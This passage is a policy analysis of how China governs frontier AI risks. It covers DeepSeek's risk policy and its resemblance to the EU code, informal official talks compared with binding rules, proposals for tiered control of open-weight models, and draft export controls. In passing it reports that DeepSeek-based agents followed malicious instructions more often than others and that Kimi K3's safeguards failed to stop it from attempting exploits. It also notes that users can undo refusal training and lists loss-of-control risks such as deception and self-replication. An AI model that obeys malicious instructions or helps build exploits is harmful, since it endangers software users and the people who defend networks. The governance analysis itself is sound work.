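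Criticism from the United States could have mattered more, because Chinese developers compete for customers abroad. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. SemiAnalysis's count and Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 added to the criticism in autumn 2026. DeepSeek's promises on model cards and tests without filters address these complaints fairly directly, but they don't address Anthropic's accusation of distillation, which concerns copying.

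The timing rules out some of these links. Z.ai announced its delay weeks before Anthropic criticised GLM-5.3. Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before the count appeared on 9 October, since it released the finished model two weeks later. American companies may also have set an example. Cheng contrasts DeepSeek's policy with announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic on 1 December that they would slow down to strengthen security and alignment. Liu Xiaojie cites November statements in which OpenAI described pausing internal training and Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model.

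The content of DeepSeek's policy suggests European influence. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always consider.

| DeepSeek's policy | EU code | Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Cyber offence | Cyber offence |
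| Chemical and biological risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Persuasion |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion |

DeepSeek's four areas match the code's almost exactly, apart from radiological and nuclear risks. Its summary also uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk" and, like the code, calls for considering a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, defining risk tiers and leaving a safety margin. The code also provides for publishing a summary of a company's framework, as DeepSeek did.

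DeepSeek would have a practical reason to follow the code. The AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based, and its open-source exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk. The Act allowed the European Commission to fine such companies from August 2026.

However, the similar wording may show where DeepSeek found its categories, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek wanted a policy. Researchers in China, Europe and the United States read each other's work, and the Shanghai tests cover many of the same topics. DeepSeek could have decided to write a policy because of pressure in Beijing and then borrowed a European structure. The EU's code also does little to explain why Moonshot and MiniMax restricted hacking in particular.

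The companies may have had commercial reasons. A developer that delays releasing its weights keeps customers paying for its own service for longer, and citing safety looks better than citing revenue. This could explain Z.ai's delay, but not Moonshot's decision to make its model less capable in one area.

### What would tell the causes apart?

These causes could all have operated together, but they predict different things.

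| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Official pressure | Records of officials asking for tests or delays, or companies changing soon after attending a meeting while similar companies did not |
| Industry commitments | Signatories acting earlier than comparable companies that had not signed |
| Foreign criticism | New safeguards that address a specific complaint and appear soon after it |
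| The EU's code | A signature, reports to the European Commission, or different release decisions for models not offered in the EU |
| Commercial interest | Longer delays for the most profitable models, whatever their test results |

Internal documents would help most. If DeepSeek's first drafts date from early 2026, the *Qiushi* article and the Trump–Xi meeting can't explain why the company decided to write a policy, though they might explain when it published the policy. Former employees could also say whether a regulator asked to see the risk test results.

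How a company restricts a model may also indicate its motive. A developer worried about misuse would limit dangerous capabilities for both Chinese and foreign users, while one worried about technology leakage would give trusted Chinese institutions access and exclude foreigners, as MiniMax has done with M4. Researchers could distinguish the two motives by finding out whether Chinese users must also pass security checks, and whether MiniMax withholds capabilities that have no obvious use in an attack.

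DeepSeek's first L2 model will test more directly whether the policy changes anything. If the model card shows a serious cyber risk and the company delays the weights while a competitor publishes a similar model, the policy will have put DeepSeek at a disadvantage. If every model turns out to be L1, or the committee approves each release without publishing its reasons, outsiders will have little evidence of a change. SemiAnalysis could also repeat its count for models released after 3 December 2026, separating flagship models from minor variants and frontier-risk tests from tests of content.

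## Why does China use talks for frontier risks, and will binding rules follow?

When officials worry about a model, they can apply a published rule or talk to the company that made it. One case shows how much this choice matters.

### One model, two routes

Suppose a start-up in Chengdu has trained a model that finds exploitable flaws in widely used software. It plans to launch a chatbot based on the model and publish the weights in four weeks. Such models exist. Ma reports that MiniMax's M4 found and patched many serious flaws in open-source code without relying on known vulnerability reports.

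Under the binding rules, officials would notice the chatbot first, because the start-up has to file it with the provincial internet regulator. The security assessment mainly checks for unacceptable answers. The company's ethics committee might also review the project. Since October 2026, the start-up has also had to judge whether its technology is on the export list and, if so, register before publishing the weights. None of these steps requires anyone to test the model's hacking ability.

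The regulator could delay the chatbot, but it has no equally clear power over the weights. Under the draft export controls, AI that finds vulnerabilities would need a licence, but open-source releases would get one automatically. If the model also wrote attack code, it might fall into the prohibited category, and the start-up itself would have to decide whether it did.

Officials who rely on talks could call a meeting on the strength of a benchmark score or a foreign news report. They could ask the start-up for its internal test results or suggest that it send the model to an institute such as CAICT. They could also request a month's delay, a weaker public version, or early access for the people who defend important networks. A rule that offered all these options would take months to write. But the start-up might not know whether a request was optional, and it would have no formal decision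 to challenge.

| | Binding rules | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers attention? | Filing, ethics review or export registration | Anything that worries an official |
| Who tests for hacking ability? | Nobody has to | The company, or an institute that officials suggest |
| Who can stop the weights? | No agency clearly can | Any agency the company is afraid to refuse |
| What becomes public? | The filing, and some penalties | Often nothing |
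| Can the company appeal? | Yes, against a penalty | Probably not, unless a formal decision follows |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to this case in July 2026. The company launched the model on 16 July and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). A joint US–UK government analysis, cited by Webster, rated the leading Chinese models well behind the leading American ones at cyberattacks, but found that K3's safeguards did not stop the model from trying to develop exploits.

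Officials therefore had 11 days when an informal request might have kept the weights private. Webster concludes that they did not see the release as an unacceptable risk. It is equally possible that they did not clearly understand the risk, since no agency was required to test the model.

### Why talk instead of writing a rule?

Any explanation of China's approach has to account for why no binding rule covers frontier risks and why officials use talks in the meantime. It also has to fit the fact that most of the known meetings were about keeping technology in China, while there is much less evidence of talks about preventing harm.

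Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that China's AI rules protect the public less than they appear to and mainly signal to industry that the state wants AI to grow. She considers this leniency strategic, but warns that regulation could fall so far behind the technology that accidents follow.

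Officials have particular reasons to be lenient with open-weight models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang explain that publishing weights partly makes up for this shortage, because developers elsewhere improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. A rule that delayed releases would put some of these benefits at risk.

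The agencies softened the 2023 generative AI measures after industry objected, which supports Zhang's argument. But the same authorities imposed expensive requirements on chatbots and AI companions, and they blocked the sale of Manus. They accept slower growth when they consider a danger pressing. Concern for growth can therefore explain the use of talks for frontier risks only if officials think those risks are still distant or manageable.

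Brian Tse of Concordia AI told AFP that Beijing sees AI as "closer to electricity or the automobile" than to a "god-in-a-box". On this view, AI is very useful and regulation can keep it manageable, though recent incidents may be changing officials' minds.

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defends a gradual approach in Legal Daily's *Give Prominence to Encouraging Innovation and Supporting Development* (2026). He says China should first write narrow rules for urgent problems and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe. He also says lawmakers should first understand how AI develops, how people use it and how well existing rules work.

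Webster suggests that officials may feel able to wait because the leading open Chinese models were thought to be about six months behind the American ones in August 2026. Dangers such as loss of control would therefore probably appear in the United States first, and Beijing could then block a release or copy whatever safeguards had worked.

Uncertainty about the risks explains the use of talks better than a need for speed does. Experts have not agreed on how much hacking ability is too much. Speed is a weaker explanation because Chinese agencies can write binding rules quickly. They issued the generative AI measures less than eight months after ChatGPT appeared, and finalized the companion rules less than four months after releasing the draft.

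But Chinese officials could require companies to report what they know without deciding which models are too dangerous to release. California's SB 53, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, already requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report the most urgent incidents within 24 hours.

Officials may also hold talks because companies know more than officials do. The commerce ministry said it heard the main companies' views before publishing its draft export controls, and CAC staff reportedly questioned employees at DeepSeek and Moonshot about a suspected data leak. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, suggests that Beijing wanted arrangements with developers similar to those the US government has for controlling access to dangerous models.

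This explanation fits the meetings on exports better than the lack of rules on frontier risk. There is no public record of officials asking a developer for the results of hacking tests. Officials could also collect such results more reliably through a reporting duty, because it would apply to companies that preferred not to share them.

Asia Society's analysts found that no Chinese body has both expertise in frontier risk and authority over it. They add that the testing institutes appear to lack channels to the police's cyber specialists that would let the institutes test models under classified conditions. The analysts believe that Xi has deliberately spread responsibility for AI among several senior leaders.

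Despite their division, the agencies have regulated together. Seven of them signed the generative AI measures, and ten issued the ethics review rules. But division may have affected what kind of rule they produce. The commerce ministry led the talks about advanced models, and these resulted in a draft export control, which is the kind of tool that ministry has. A testing institute with legal powers might have proposed a test instead.

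The government may also see no need for a formal order when companies already depend on the state. Webster writes that it could certainly stop a release "through legal or other means". AI staff reportedly need approval before travelling abroad, which gives the state one way to put pressure on companies.

In *High Wire* (2024), Angela Zhang describes how Chinese regulators can tolerate a practice for years, then act suddenly and harshly when the top leadership changes its priorities. Didi is the example companies are most likely to remember. Such crackdowns give them good reason to look for early signs of official displeasure.

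But leverage has limits. Ctrip apparently kept up its practices after two local talks, and Manus moved to Singapore, so the NDRC had to block its sale with a formal order. Officials also have plenty of leverage over what chatbots say, yet they wrote detailed rules for that. Leverage can explain why officials are comfortable without a rule on frontier risks, but growth and uncertainty are probably bigger reasons they haven't written one.

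### Objections to governing by talks

The most obvious problem with these talks is secrecy. If the Chengdu start-up delayed releasing its weights after a meeting, other developers would not learn what had worried the officials. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell why MiniMax decided to withhold some of M4's abilities. An academic whom Ma quotes calls the recent restrictions by Chinese companies "self-initiated". That may be true, but MiniMax could have made the same announcement if officials had asked for the restrictions.

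Some secrecy is justified because publishing exactly what a model can attack would help attackers. The US government accepts this argument. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities, and developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release. But the order is public, so American companies know that the process exists and that they may decline. Chinese officials could likewise publish a review procedure while keeping the test questions secret.

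Talks also make it easier to treat similar companies differently. For example, Reuters did not name Moonshot among the participants in the commerce ministry's meetings, and Moonshot released K3 a few weeks later. Without a published standard, a company asked to delay a release cannot show that officials let a competitor release an equally dangerous model.

Officials could reply that two models with the same test scores are not always equally dangerous. A model that needs millions of dollars' worth of hardware is less useful to a small criminal group than one that runs on a single computer, and a fixed threshold might miss that difference. Dai Xin, vice-dean of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily that AI legislation should specify who decides each matter and by what procedure. Officials could then still judge each model individually, but a company would know whose decision to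 challenge.

Another worry is that large companies will use private meetings to weaken future rules. Developers have an interest in loose limits on open releases, and the people an attack would harm are not known to have attended. Officials do need technical advice, as the first draft of the 2023 generative AI measures showed. But they could get it from companies and still publish what they are considering, as the CAC did when it released that draft for public comment.

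Outsiders also can't check whether a company has kept a promise made in private. Open weights partly solve this problem because anyone with enough computing power can run tests on them, such as Concordia AI's shutdown tests. But these tests come too late to prevent the release, and outsiders can't test a model that the company uses only internally, or the version of M4 that MiniMax offers only to selected Chinese institutions.

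### Did earlier rules begin as soft measures?

Several binding AI rules, including those on algorithms, deepfakes and labelling, grew out of voluntary work. A rule on foreign listings also followed the reported advice to Didi.

Zhi treats this sequence as a deliberate method. He says court cases, local laws and experiments can provide the experience needed for a national law. He also wants to move algorithm filing and security assessments from ministry-level regulations into higher-ranking law, which would give them more authority.

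The progression from soft measures to binding rules looks more reliable in hindsight than it is, because people trace existing rules back to their origins and forget the soft measures that never became binding. The record on frontier risk is also discouraging. TC260 warned in 2024 about models that write malware or copy themselves, but the 2025 filing standard did not require tests for either.

Zhang and colleagues find that standard more encouraging, saying its numerical thresholds show that regulators are willing to impose standards based on capability. But the thresholds mostly concern whether a model's answers are acceptable. Testing what the model could do for an attacker would require different expertise and a judgement about how much danger to accept.

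Voluntary guidance can also accompany binding rules, so a new guide or commitment is not always the draft of a future law. Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026), a law firm's newsletter covering April and May, lists both the binding measures on ethics review and a new TC260 guide to the ethical safety of AI applications.

Local governments are also experimenting with AI legislation. Southcn's *Building an Institutional Framework for AI Development* (2026) reports that Guangdong invited public comments on a draft AI regulation in September. *Local Governments Explore AI Legislation* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua's magazine Outlook, presents such laws as preparation for more forward-looking rules on AI safety. Guangdong's draft would be a useful trial of rules for frontier risk only if it covered dangerous models as well as support for industry.

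### Three tiers for open-source models

The most specific proposal for open-weight models came from a May 2026 roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's Intellectual Property Court. Cheung and Wang write that Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, suggested treating more sensitive technology more strictly.

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Filing with the regulator |
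| Strategic and frontier | Security assessment and substantive export controls |
| Core technology bearing on national security | No open release in principle, or only a limited one under strict control |

The Chengdu start-up's model would probably belong in the middle tier, so somebody would have to assess it before the company published the weights. This would fill an important gap in the current rules. But if officials decided that the model's ability to find software flaws affected national security, they could move it to the top tier and prevent an open release. The proposal does not specify who would decide where the top tier begins or which tests they would use.

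Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, proposes a simpler but harsher rule. Her "negative list" would bar developers from publishing the weights of models that could help someone synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the ban on models that can find vulnerabilities would cover almost every good programming model, because programmers use them to find mistakes in code. A workable version would need to specify how serious the flaws must be and how much help the model must give.

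A strong argument for tiers, which Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised at the roundtable, is that nobody can recall model weights once they are public. This makes checks before release more valuable for open models than for closed ones.

An engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) gave Cheung and Wang a reason to think strict controls are unnecessary. He said few people have enough computing power to use the largest models at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. Zhipu publishes its models' weights, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Webster makes the related point that an attacker would also need expertise to find and exploit flaws. Both arguments weaken as computing gets cheaper and AI agents do more of the skilled work.

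Gu also gave a security reason for keeping models open, calling open weights "digital infrastructure" with implications for sovereignty. The government, banks and the armed forces can run an open-weight model offline on secret data, and no foreign provider can cut off their access. Even officials who care mostly about security may therefore resist a broad ban on open models. Chen's proposal would restrict only the few models that officials worry about most and leave the rest available.

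Cheung and Wang write that Beijing is "converging" on tiered governance, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. They acknowledge that the system has not reached legislation. Chen made his proposal at an experts' meeting, and in July an account run by the state broadcaster explained similar ideas to the public. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* called the system an unofficial proposal and advised businesses to watch how Chinese companies release their next models.

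### Export limits may arrive first

The draft export controls are further along than Chen's scheme because two ministries have published them and collected comments. They could also become the legal basis for a similar scheme. The ministries could keep automatic licences for ordinary open-source models but require a full review of the most capable ones. Officials would then have a formal way to delay or block the release of the Chengdu start-up's weights.

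In the summer talks, officials considered options as strict as barring the public release of the most advanced models, according to the US think tank CNAS (2026). The October draft was much less strict.

Export law would still do little about misuse inside China. A security assessment covering releases at home and abroad would deal with the danger more directly.

### The status of a general AI law

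A general law could create such an assessment, but China has not published an official draft. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature. Later plans changed the wording from a standalone law to legislation on AI's "healthy development", according to the legal guide Chambers.

The change in wording could mean that officials had become less interested in a comprehensive law. A scholar quoted by Geopolitechs argues instead that it reflects a broader plan to coordinate an AI law with rules on data, algorithms and particular uses. The plans for 2026 partly support both readings.

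The State Council's plan, published in May, calls for faster work on "comprehensive" AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The legislature gave the project a lower priority. The *2026 NPCSC Legislative Plan*, issued by the National People's Congress Standing Committee, lists 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first review. AI legislation is in neither group but appears among the preparatory projects, which officials should research and draft, and which will be reviewed only if circumstances allow.

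The NDRC has sounded more eager. On 31 July, its spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said it would speed up the legislative process for an "AI Law", according to IT Home's *NDRC to Speed Up the Legislative Process for the AI Law* (2026). On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's innovation department, promised to accelerate "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines covering AI's whole life cycle, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026).

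Three days later, the Standing Committee ended a session in which it passed several new laws, including ones on cross-border corruption and Antarctica. It also ratified the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led international body. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) mentions no AI bill. The Standing Committee normally reviews a bill three times before passing it, so an AI law is unlikely before the second half of 2027, even if the committee receives a bill early that year.

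Scholars have written their own draft AI laws. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led a group that wrote a "model law", and Zhejiang University's version appeared in October 2026. Lawmakers may borrow from these texts, but neither is an official bill.

A general law might not cover frontier risks well. Standards for AI's whole life cycle could cover training and internal use, which the current rules largely miss. In the July speech that MIRI excerpts, Xi also called for laws to keep AI under human control. But Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years are access to data and computing power, stronger filing and assessment rules, legal liability and international cooperation, and he does not mention tests for dangerous capabilities. If lawmakers share his priorities, China could pass an AI law and still handle the Chengdu start-up's model through talks.

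Courts may make developers more careful in the meantime. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion that makes providers of generative AI software liable for harm only if they were at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe a higher duty of care as their systems become more autonomous. If someone used the start-up's model in an attack, a victim might argue that the company should have tested it first. But the case would come only after the harm, and the victim would still have to show that the company was at fault.

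### What could speed up a binding rule?

A serious incident would be the most likely trigger for restrictions. Webster thinks officials might restrict open releases if a Chinese model helped attackers damage important systems, or if researchers showed that a model could help create a dangerous pathogen. A disaster involving a Chinese model could also harm the country's reputation, as the Covid-19 pandemic did. He doubts that fear of political dissent will lead to a ban, because officials already have extensive control over online communication in China.

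More capable models could have the same effect without an incident. Mark Witzke, who researches technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might decide, as the United States had, that the strongest models were too dangerous to release, especially openly. K3's release shows that in July officials either had not reached this conclusion or had not acted on it.

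Even then, a ban is only one option. Webster mentions removing dangerous information from training data and training models to refuse harmful requests. Officials could require either measure and still allow open releases, though users could undo the refusal training.

The authorities could also act before a general law is ready by adding tests for hacking and biological misuse to the filing process, much as Zhang and colleagues propose. Officials would then see the Chengdu start-up's results before its chatbot opened. The results would better inform a talk about the weights, but officials would still need a separate rule to block the download.
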